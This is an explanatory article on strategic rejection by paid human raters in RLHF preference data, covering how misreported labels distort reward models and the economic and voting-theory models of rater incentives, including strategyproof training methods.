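# Strategic rejection by human raters in preference data collection

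## How a rater's rejection becomes part of a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements. A rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeler") reads a language model's answers and records whether an answer is good, or which of two is better. Developers collect thousands of these records, called preference data, and train a second model on them. This reward model can score any output, including outputs that no person has seen, and developers use its scores to train the language model further.

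Preference data collection depends on raters reporting what they think. Most raters are paid and audited, and they can lose the work. A rater may therefore sometimes benefit from strategic rejection, which means marking an output as failed while privately thinking it is good. The reward model is trained only on the recorded verdict, even when it differs from the rater's opinion.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counted roughly 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of those people could hold open conversations with a model as well as rate fixed answers, so the number of exchanges is not a count of preference labels. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 also lists "preference selection" among the tasks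 of workers whom Anthropic engages through data work platforms, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms.

### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Laboratories publish little about how they collect preference data today, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Each rater saw a prompt, often one that a customer had typed into OpenAI's test interface, and ranked four to nine outputs. The researchers then broke each ranking into pairs with a winner and a loser, so four outputs gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36.

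One dishonest placement can therefore reverse many comparisons. A rater who moves the best of nine outputs to the bottom of the list and leaves the rest in order reverses 8 of the 36 pairs.

The reward model for InstructGPT learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage of training, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much.

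When several raters judge the same output, developers have to combine their verdicts before training, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend just as much on the rater's honesty.

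Rating interfaces also vary. Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* shows some that let the rater declare a tie, an eight-point scale that forces the rater to favor one response, and a plain thumbs up or down. Lambert notes that almost everyone who trains on comparisons reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected". A method built for one-bit labels can also train on a thumbs-down for a single output. By this stage, the rater's reason for the verdict is lost unless someone stored it separately.

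To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Give output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair that many people have judged, the best-fitting gap r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the odds, meaning the share who chose A divided by the share who chose B.

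When a reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the two outputs' scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A rater who is harsh about everything doesn't affect pairwise data, because they still have to pick one of the two outputs. To reject a good output, they must choose a worse one over it. With accept/reject labels, the same rater can reject both outputs, so their harshness does affect the data.

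### What counts as strategic

Strategic rejection occurs when a rater rejects an output they privately judge good because rejecting it serves them better than accepting it. The benefit may be money, saved time, avoiding a penalty, or influence over the final model. Several other causes produce the same recorded label, and it is easy to lump them together as "noise".

A rater who misses a bug and fails the wrong program has made an honest error, because the rating reflects what the rater mistakenly believes. Such errors should be most common when the options are close. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) builds that assumption into its simulations, where labels flip often when the things compared are nearly equal in strength and rarely when they are far apart.

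Raters can disagree honestly without any of them making a mistake. InstructGPT's raters had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement was surely due to inattention, but people also differ about which answer is more helpful.

Careless clicks are unrelated to the output being rated. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models them as labels drawn at random from the whole scale, as might happen when a rater is tired. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to argue that some raters answer without having a preference to report.

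In strategic rejection, a rater holds a view, reports the opposite, and benefits from doing so. No single label can reveal this. Detecting it requires either changing the incentive to see whether the ratings change too, or finding a pattern across many labels that error and carelessness would not produce.

Raters can also engage in strategic acceptance, which is passing an output they think is bad, perhaps because a rejection needs a written justification and an acceptance doesn't. Whether a scheme encourages strategic rejection or strategic acceptance depends on what it pays for. In pairwise data, a single click does both, since rejecting the better output also accepts the worse one.

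### What reversed labels do to the scores

Suppose that honest raters choose the better output 80% of the time on a certain kind of pair. The table shows the score gap that a reward model would fit to their labels, and how that gap changes when some of the labels are reversed.

| Labels | Share choosing the better output | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% reversed at random | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% | 0.75 |
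| 40% reversed, only where the better output has a certain trait | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% | 0.24 for outputs with the trait, 1.39 for the rest |

The calculations use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula from *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) for raters who reverse their labels with a fixed probability.

Randomly reversing labels narrows the gap between outputs but keeps their order. A developer who knows the reversal rate can recover the original preference rate. In this case, subtracting 0.2 from 0.68 and dividing by 0.6 gives the original 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the equivalent correction for DPO and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. The correction fails at a reversal rate of 50% because the labels no longer carry any information.

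Reversals tied to a trait cause a different problem. Suppose raters expect a reviewer to mark down answers that frankly admit uncertainty, and so reject some of these answers despite preferring them. The reward model then learns to undervalue candour, giving candid answers a lead of 0.24 instead of the 1.39 that the raters' actual preferences would produce.

The correction for random noise makes this worse. If half of all pairs involve the trait, the average rate of reversal is 20%, as in the random case. A developer who knows only that average and corrects every pair by it raises the preference rate for candid answers from 56% to 60%. The same correction raises the rate in the untampered pairs from 80% to 100%, which no finite gap in scores can produce.

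Even these figures make the reward model look better than it is, because they assume that raters reverse their labels in both directions, so that some who dislike the candid answer vote for it. A strategic rater has no reason to do that. If raters reject the candid answer in 40% of the cases where they privately prefer it, and otherwise report honestly, it wins 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. The gap becomes −0.08, and the reward model ranks the worse output first.

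Fine-tuning can enlarge the shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) derive this effect for raters whose judgement shifts under strain. They offer a hypothesis without data from real raters, but the algebra holds for any systematic shift. An ideally trained model's odds of writing one output rather than another are multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the change in the reward gap between the two outputs and β is the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting model. In the example, the gap falls by 1.15, so with β = 0.5 the odds of the candid answer fall to about a tenth of what honest labels would have given. Real training never quite reaches that ideal, so the effect in practice has to be measured.

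Collecting more labels doesn't help much here, because it averages out independent errors with no consistent direction but doesn't reduce a shared bias. Raters who have the same vendor and pay scheme may well be biased in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate how clustering reduces precision with an example in which 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF raters.

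Trait-linked reversals do not always change the direction of preference that a reward model learns. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated labels whose chance of being wrong rose with a feature irrelevant to quality. When the features of the outputs followed a bell curve, the model still learned the right direction, much as it did under random flips. When the distributions were lopsided, the paper reports error in the direction as well. In that case, its remedy of giving suspicious labels less weight had the lowest error of the methods compared, but only after tuning on clean validation data, so a developer who wants to use it must already have some labels known to be honest.

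The need for an outside anchor extends beyond this case. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* points out a symmetry in models that estimate how far to trust each rater and allow the trust to be negative. Reversing the sign of every reward and of every rater's trust leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. A developer therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether honest raters like an output or dishonest ones dislike it.

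### The instruments that bear on the choice

Developers don't simply observe preferences. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, they elicit feedback through a mechanism, and the people inside it may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. The mechanism for paid raters usually combines several of these instruments:

- Pay per task favours whichever verdict is quicker to give, while pay per hour weakens that motive.
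- A bonus adds money for a good result on some measure of quality, and gives the rater a stake in how the measure works.
- Golden questions are items with known answers, which the developer mixes into the work to check the rater.
- An agreement score records how often a rater's verdicts match those of colleagues or the final combined verdict.
- Review by other raters puts a second person in a position to overturn a judgement, so that the first has a reason to anticipate the reviewer.
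- Removal ends a rater's access to the work, and with it all future pay.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers as the traditional controls on professional annotators, and treats them as infeasible for anonymous chatbot users. Coyne recounts that OpenAI applied a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with its own researchers when it chose paid raters for InstructGPT. In a project of the same year, Anthropic's researchers did not filter their paid raters on agreement and banned only a few whose data were very poor.

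### What the rater was asked to supply

So far "good" has meant good in the rater's own opinion, which isn't always what the developer wants to know. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement can play.

On the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case, so the right judgment is the one the designers would have made. If a rater admires a candid answer but knows that the company wants a confident tone, rejecting the answer is accurate, and accepting it out of personal taste would be a misreport. Under this model, it makes sense to check raters against the designers' own labels and remove those who diverge too much.

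On the evidence model, raters give the designers information they lack. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A rater who believes the dose is right but fails the answer because colleagues probably will has misreported, and the label loses the independent information that made it worth paying for. The information may also be about a community, such as what its members find offensive. If the question is whether most people would object, a rater who personally doesn't mind can honestly answer yes. Agreement scores suit questions of fact reasonably well but suit questions about a community badly, because its members really do differ and the developer is trying to learn the spread of opinion.

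Under the authority model, raters have a say in how the system should behave because they are a representative sample of the public. Raters should therefore give the developer their own verdicts rather than vote as the designers or other raters would. By Coyne's argument, neither agreement scores nor the designers' labels are a proper check on those verdicts.

The definition of strategic rejection must therefore require that the rater thinks the output is good *by the standard they were asked to apply*. Often that standard is unclear. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. A rater who guesses that the company wants strictness, and rejects an output for that reason, has not misreported anything.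 Their label may look identical to one from a rater who knew that the question was about their own opinion but rejected the output to avoid failing an audit.

Some pipelines also discourage the answers they are meant to collect. If a developer wants to learn community standards but drops raters who disagree with the designers, the remaining raters have a reason to report the designers' view instead of the community's. Coyne reaches this conclusion through conceptual analysis and leaves the question of how such design choices affect raters' behavior to empirical work.

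## Models of when rejecting a good output pays the rater

Economic theory offers some predictions about how raters respond to developers' checks. The relevant models assume that raters care about pay and standing but not about how the trained model turns out. Economists built most of these models to describe financial analysts, managers and other experts, so they need some adaptation before they apply to preference labels. Such a model can show that a pay scheme makes rejecting a good output profitable, but not that raters notice the opportunity or take it.

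### When a wrong acceptance costs more

Suppose a rater has to accept or reject an output and believes that it is good with probability q. Accepting a bad output costs the rater c_A, and rejecting a good one costs c_R. The cost may be a lost bonus, a lower quality score or a higher risk of removal. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_A and rejecting has an expected cost of q × c_R, so the rater does better by accepting only when

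q > c_A / (c_A + c_R)

If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad for the rater, the threshold is 0.5, and the rater accepts any output that seems more likely good than bad. If a wrong acceptance is ten times worse, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. A rater who is 80% sure that an output is good then rejects it, because accepting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and rejecting has an expected loss of only 0.8. Strategic rejection happens between 0.5 and 0.91, where the rater thinks the output is probably good but isn't sure enough to accept it.

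A rater's expected penalty for a mistake depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the size of the penalty. If a reviewer checks 20% of acceptances and 2% of rejections, the expected penalty is ten times higher for a wrong acceptance than for a wrong rejection, even though the penalty for each caught mistake is the same. Pairwise tasks can have the same imbalance when one response is riskier to endorse, such as a detailed medical answer next to a refusal.

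Wrong acceptances are plausibly more visible than wrong rejections, because people use accepted outputs and may find their flaws, but may never look at rejected ones again. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, model an expert who faces this asymmetry. The expert can recommend a risky action, which then succeeds or fails in public, or a safe action, whose outcome reveals nothing. The expert recommends the risky action only when their private evidence is stronger than some cutoff. A higher prior chance of success lowers the cutoff.

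In the model, the cutoff rises with reputation at high levels of reputation, so the most respected experts recommend risk less often and are right more often when they do. Similarly, raters with the best records would reject borderline outputs most often. But this result depends on the reputational payoff from risky advice, compared with safe advice, falling as the expert's reputation rises, which is close to assuming the result. Nobody has established that this condition holds for raters.

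A bonus paid only when risky advice succeeds lowers the cutoff, and Lukyanov and colleagues show that an employer can reach any higher rate of risky advice by choosing the right bonus. For raters, the bonus could be a payment for each acceptance that a reviewer later confirms. If it is too large, the rater accepts some outputs that are probably bad. The rater also does this whenever c_R is greater than c_A, for instance when contributors can appeal against a rejection but nobody complains about an acceptance. Paying for each confirmed model failure raises the cutoff, since a rater who accepts a bad output gives up the payment.

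If a penalty gap causes the errors, swapping the two penalties should reverse the direction of the errors. Verdicts should change most for outputs that raters are unsure about and stay the same for outputs that are plainly good or bad.

### When one verdict takes more work

A rater pays the cost of extra work whether or not the verdict is right. Let e_A be the cost of the work that comes with accepting and e_R the cost of the work that comes with rejecting. The rule becomes

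q > (c_A + e_A − e_R) / (c_A + c_R)

Suppose that each kind of mistake costs 1. If accepting requires a written justification that costs the rater 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If rejecting requires a rewrite that costs 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the rater accepts many outputs they think are probably bad. Effort matters most when audits are weak, because c_A and c_R are then small. Once the extra work of accepting costs more than c_R, the rater does best by rejecting every output, however good.

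In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when rejecting takes more work. They recruited 2,784 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had suggested the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.

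Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, as expected if they had lowered their threshold for accepting. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. They may also have rejected fewer right figures because, in looking for the right figure, they discovered that the suggested one was correct. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to save work as weak and did not test the opposite case, in which accepting takes more work.

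The experiment also gives reason for caution about any model based on pay. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this had no consistent effect on their verdicts. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already trying as hard as they could. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with participants who viewed it less favourably rejecting more of its suggestions, including correct ones. A high rejection rate can therefore come from honest distrust as well as from strategy.

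Sometimes accepting an output takes no work. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI assistant, describes participants who kept suggestions they only loosely agreed with because the text was already in the editor. One said suggestions were "more like a default". These were writers rather than paid raters, but a rating form with "accept" already selected would similarly encourage raters to accept.

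A developer could test the effort explanation by requiring the same short comment for both verdicts. If raters were rejecting outputs to save effort, rejections should fall even though the penalties haven't changed. Any rejections caused by a penalty gap would continue.

### When pay depends on agreement

Raters can have reason to reject good outputs even when both mistakes carry the same penalty and both verdicts take the same work, for example when their pay depends on matching the consensus. The threshold stays at 0.5, but q is now the chance that the consensus will accept the output, which may be much lower than the chance that the output is good.

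Suppose the consensus accepts 100 of 1,000 outputs, and a rater's impression of each output matches the consensus verdict 70% of the time. The rater will have a favourable impression of 70 of the 100 accepted outputs and 270 of the 900 rejected ones. The consensus therefore accepts only 70 of the 340 outputs the rater likes, or about 21%, so a rater who wants to agree with the consensus should reject them.

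| Share the consensus accepts | Chance of acceptance after a favourable impression | Chance of acceptance after an unfavourable impression | Verdict that agrees most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5% | Always reject |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | The rater's own impression |
| 90% | 95% | 79% | Always accept |

In a lenient pool, the same rule leads raters to accept too many outputs. If a rater's impressions are right 70% of the time, reporting them honestly is the best policy only if the consensus accepts between 30% and 70% of outputs.

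A rater in this example may reject the output honestly. If the question is factual and the consensus is usually right, a rater who knows that 90% of outputs fail has good reason to doubt a favourable impression, and may sincerely conclude that the output is probably bad. The developer then learns nothing from the label beyond the base rate. The rejection is strategic only if the rater still thinks the output is good but expects colleagues to reject it because they are stricter or are protecting their own scores.

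Agreement pay can also reinforce the rejections it encourages. If every rater follows the example and rejects everything, the acceptance rate falls from 10% to zero and everyone has a perfect agreement score. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes this outcome under output agreement, a scheme that pays a rater for matching one other rater on the same task. Raters who all give the same answer receive the maximum payment. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) points out that they don't even have to read the work, and proposes subtracting the agreement expected from raters who answer blindly.

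Honesty is a stable outcome under output agreement only if a rater who sees an output as good thinks it more likely than not that the other rater does too, and the same holds for outputs seen as bad. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that a similar condition is enough even when raters begin with different beliefs. The strict pool does not meet the output agreement condition, because when a rater with a favourable impression is matched with one honest colleague whose impressions are equally reliable, the colleague accepts only 38% of the time.

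Adjusting the payment can fix this case. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) proposes making the payment for each kind of agreement inversely proportional to the square root of its probability, so that common agreements pay less. In the strict pool, two honest raters would both accept 13% of outputs and both reject 45%, so agreeing on an acceptance would pay about 1.86 times as much as agreeing on a rejection. A rater with a favourable impression would then earn 0.38 × 1.86 = 0.71 on average by accepting, compared with 0.62 by rejecting. A rater with an unfavourable impression would still earn more by rejecting.

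According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), raters under plain output agreement are guessing the majority opinion and have no reason to report anything that only they know. The paper mentions that the common tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own opinion can keep them honest. A rater who likes an answer and wrongly believes that everyone else does too will accept it.

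Rules of this type exist outside paid labelling. In Community Notes, volunteers rate notes attached to posts on X, and the system scores each volunteer partly by whether their ratings match the notes' final status.

A developer could test whether raters reject good outputs because they are paid to agree with colleagues or because wrongly accepting an output is penalized more than wrongly rejecting one. The developer would tell raters that the colleagues they are compared with have received stricter instructions, without making the outputs worse or changing the penalties. Raters who want to match their colleagues should then reject more, while raters who only fear being wrong about the output should reject at the same rate.

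### When a reviewer is judging the rater's skill

Even without agreement pay, a rater may lean towards the expected verdict to look competent. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who reports on a fact and wants an evaluator to think they are able. The evaluator later learns the truth and compares it with the report. In the simplest version, there are two possible answers and the expert doesn't know their own ability. Their reputation improves if they are right and suffers if they are wrong. If one answer is much more likely at the outset, the expert gives that answer even when their own evidence points to the other.

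When the expert's evidence is right 70% of the time, the expert can be honest only if the initial probability of each answer is between 30% and 70%, the same limits as in the table. If 10% of the outputs in a pool are good, the expert will reject all of them, and if 90% are good, the expert will accept all of them. Some of these reports match what the expert believes after taking the initial probabilities into account, so the model describes lost information more often than outright lying.

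Finer scales don't solve the problem. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) finds that when evidence varies in strength, an expert can at best credibly convey which way it points, not how strongly. If that carries over to raters, much of the detail in an eight-point preference scale is unreliable, though the loss is small for developers who, as Lambert describes, keep only "chosen" and "rejected". The paper also finds that experts who speak in turn, after hearing what the others said, eventually stop adding information and repeat the prevailing view, even though some doubt about the truth remains. Reviewers who can see the first rater's verdict are in a similar position.

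Ranking raters against one another doesn't change the incentives in the *Reputational cheap talk* model if their errors are independent and their payoff has a fairly standard form. This result doesn't cover contests in which only the top-rated person wins anything.

#### Rejecting in order to look independent

People who want to look skilled can also move away from the expected answer. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who makes a forecast with help from an algorithm. The worker is either low-skill or high-skill, with equal probability, and knows which. The algorithm is more accurate than a low-skill worker and less accurate than a high-skill one. A manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and finally the outcome, and updates their opinion of the worker. The worker wants the manager to see them as high-skill.

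Forecasts would be most accurate if low-skill workers followed the algorithm and high-skill workers followed their own judgement. Weitzner shows that this arrangement is unstable. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, overriding it would prove skill, and every low-skill worker would want to do it too. In the only stable outcome where forecasts still carry information about skill, high-skill workers always report their own judgement, while low-skill workers follow the algorithm when they agree with it and sometimes override it when they disagree.

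This can make workers who have the algorithm's help less accurate on average than the algorithm alone. In Weitzner's numerical example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it only about 1.5% of the time. Average accuracy is 58.5%, compared with 60% for the algorithm alone and 61% under the ideal arrangement.

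The accuracies in that example are close together, so overriding the algorithm adds few errors. But low-skill workers still override it in about 46% of disagreements when Weitzner's equation is solved with a larger gap, where low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 80% and high-skill workers 90%. They do this even though they know their own judgement is right only 23% of the time when they disagree with the algorithm, because always following it would mark them as replaceable.

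In preference labelling, the algorithm could be an automated grader whose verdict is visible to both the rater and a reviewer. A less skilled rater who doubts an output that the grader passed may conclude that the grader is probably right and still reject the output to show independence. When the grader fails an output, the same motive leads less skilled raters to accept too often.

Several conditions would remove the incentive to override a good forecast. If only the worker sees the algorithm's forecast, the manager can't infer skill from an override. A long-term wage that doesn't depend on performance also removes the incentive, although Weitzner thinks employers rarely offer one. The model also fits best when decisions are important and fairly rare, since a manager who sees many forecasts quickly learns how good the worker is. This last condition limits how well the model applies to raters.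 Someone who labels hundreds of short answers and regularly meets golden questions has little to gain from appearing independent, while an expert who reviews a few long outputs has more.

Hiding the grader's verdict from the reviewer, while still showing it to the rater, would test whether raters override the grader to look skilled. Overrides made for that reason should stop, while rejections caused by effort, pay for agreement or a penalty gap should continue.

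#### Which direction reputation pushes

The two accounts of reputation make opposite predictions when most outputs are good. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert leans towards accepting everything, whereas the low-skill worker in Weitzner's model sometimes rejects outputs to stand out.

Part of the difference is whether people know their own ability. When Ottaviani and Sørensen let the expert know it, what the expert reports depends on how the evaluator assumes experts report. If the evaluator assumes that experts report their evidence, the expert still leans towards the likely answer, though less so if they are very able. If the evaluator assumes that experts report whatever they think is most likely, only a very able expert would contradict a strong expectation, so contradicting it becomes a way to look able. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, similarly finds that decision-makers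 who care about their careers contradict prior beliefs and other people's recommendations too often.

Concern for reputation could therefore lead raters to reject good outputs, either to fit in with a strict pool or to stand out in a lenient one. Comparing how both pools rate the same outputs would show which motive is stronger, provided that raters know the usual acceptance rate.

Some laboratory evidence supports the cautious version. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, had participants report on an uncertain fact to evaluators who judged how well informed they were. Reports were more often truthful when the fact was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. The experiment also produced two patterns that the standard theory doesn't predict. The participants reported facts rather than judging AI outputs,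 and experiments on image concerns come closer to the rater's situation.

Preference data differs from these models in that standard reward model training doesn't correct for the rater's incentives. Ottaviani and Sørensen's evaluator understands the expert's incentives and allows for them, so the evaluator ends up with less information but isn't systematically misled.

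## Models of raters who misreport to steer the trained model

Some raters may care how the trained model behaves, regardless of how the work affects their pay or reputation. Suppose three raters score an output on a scale where positive numbers mean good and negative numbers mean bad, and the developer trains on the average. Their honest scores are 2, 5 and 6, which average 4.33. The first rater thinks the output is slightly good and wants the model to treat it that way. This rater can bring the average down to exactly 2 by reporting −5, which is a strategic rejection because the rater scores the output as bad while believing it is good.

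Using the median, or middle score, removes the incentive to misreport. The median of the honest scores is 5, and it stays at 5 if the first rater reports −5. If that rater reported a score above 5, the median would move further from what they want. The rater who would like a 6 can't raise the median by reporting a higher score. But the developer loses information about how strongly raters feel.

A limited scale makes exaggeration less effective but does not prevent it. If the lowest possible score is 0, the first rater can still pull the average down to 3.67.

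### Demoting a good rival

Raters who compare pairs have no scores to exaggerate, but they can still lower an output's ranking by choosing worse outputs over it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count. In an election, this rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. An output's Borda count amounts to the average share of comparisons it wins. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict about as many wins for each output as it had in the data, so outputs with more wins get higher scores.

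Suppose three raters compare four answers in every possible pair. Rater 1 honestly ranks them A, B, C, D, while Raters 2 and 3 rank them B, A, C, D. Each answer appears in nine comparisons.

| Answer | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if Rater 1 demotes B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

Rater 1 reverses only two of the 18 labels, by choosing C over B and D over B. That is enough to put A first, even though two of the three raters still choose B over A. Rater 1's choices involving A are all honest, so a reviewer who looked only at those would find nothing wrong.

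A rule based on head-to-head majorities would still choose B despite this particular lie, because B beats every other answer by two votes to one. Demoting a rival can also backfire. If Raters 2 and 3 respond by putting A last, B and C tie for first with six wins each, although everyone thinks C is only third best.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real projects meet none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count is an approximation. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from a well-known property of Borda voting and do not observe raters acting on that incentive.

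The example of a college admissions chatbot suggests which raters might want to misreport. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grant less. The students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain, but comparisons record only which answer people prefer, not how strongly. A rater who feels strongly can therefore get extra influence only by misreporting other comparisons.

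To reveal disagreements of this kind, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the two sets combined. A wide range might also flag answers that a group of raters is demoting, but sincere disagreement would widen the range too.

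### What honesty can cost

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who can shape their whole record of answers. Each rater has private weights for various traits of an output, such as brevity or the use of sources, and values the output by adding up its weighted traits. A strategic rater picks false weights and answers every comparison as if those weights were real. The developer wants to train the model with the greatest total value to all the raters.

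In one of their examples, Rater 1 cares only about one trait, say brevity, and Rater 2 only about another, say sources. Answer A has 0.5 of each trait, while answer B has 0.75 of brevity and no sources. If both raters report honestly, A's combined value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the developer chooses A. If Rater 1 pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer chooses B. Rater 1's real value rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

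In some pairs, this lie only makes Rater 1's real preference look stronger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Rater 1 would honestly choose B over A 56% of the time, and the false weights raise that to 68%. In other pairs, Rater 1 must reject the answer they prefer, for example when that answer is slightly briefer than the other but also has many more sources.

Methods designed to protect minorities can have the same weakness. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the model that does the most for whichever rater it serves worst. If Rater 2 in the example cared equally about brevity and sources, A would give both raters 0.5, while B would give Rater 2 only 0.375, so the method would choose A. But Rater 1 can claim to dislike sources, which makes A appear to give Rater 1 nothing, and the method switches to B.

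One rater who lies can eliminate almost all of the value that the raters would otherwise get. Suppose ten raters each value answer A at 0.1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. The eleventh rater falsely claims to love a trait that B has and nobody really wants, and so reports a value for B slightly above A's total of 1. The developer then chooses B, which gives the eleventh rater 0.01 but reduces the raters' combined value by 99%.

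This example depends on a single claimed preference outweighing ten honest ones. That can happen in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model because every rater has the same upper limit on the strength of their preferences, and the honest raters are far below it. If the honest raters felt as strongly as the liar pretends to, one liar among eleven could not overturn their choice.

Ruling out every lie that benefits a rater also limits the value a training method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible combined value in the worst case. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards a dishonest vote, the same voter must decide every election. They treat outputs as candidates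 and show that a strategyproof training method with a better worst case would produce a voting rule that contradicts the theorem.

In the bad case with ten raters, Rater 1 likes A best and B almost as much, while the other nine like B best and place no value on A. Choosing B gives a combined value of nearly 10, but if Rater 1 decides, the result is A, with a value of 1. Picking the deciding rater at random doesn't help when everyone has a different favorite and the same close second choice, because the second choice would be worth nearly 10 and each favorite is worth about 1. Most real disagreements are probably much milder.

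### A median for each trait

To get around the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues make stronger assumptions and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (MLEs, or maximum likelihood estimates, are here the best-fitting trait weights.) The algorithm has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's trait weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which is narrower for raters who supply more comparisons.
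3. For every combination of weights within these margins, take the median weight for each trait across raters.
4. Score each candidate model by its value under the least favorable of these medians.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

The median limits exaggeration, as it did for the three raters at the start. Scoring by the least favorable case makes the algorithm cautious about traits that the comparisons provide little information about.

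The algorithm also requires that the developer can vary every trait independently. The best model then has as much as possible of each trait with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each trait with a negative one. A false report can affect the result only by changing the sign of a median, and any such change moves the result away from what the rater actually wants.

When traits compete, a rater can again gain by lying. Suppose a model's thoroughness x and warmth y must satisfy x² + y² = 1. One rater gives both traits a weight of 2. The other two give thoroughness weights of 1 and 4, and both give warmth a weight of 1. If everyone reports honestly, the median weights are 2 for thoroughness and 1 for warmth, so the model ends up with twice as much thoroughness as warmth. The first rater wants an even balance and can get it by reporting a thoroughness weight of 1, which raises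 that rater's value from 2.68 to 2.83.

Even with independent traits, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to infer weights from noisy choices. With d traits and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term, so quadrupling each rater's comparisons halves this limit. The limit is higher for raters whose comparisons cover the range of possible outputs poorly.

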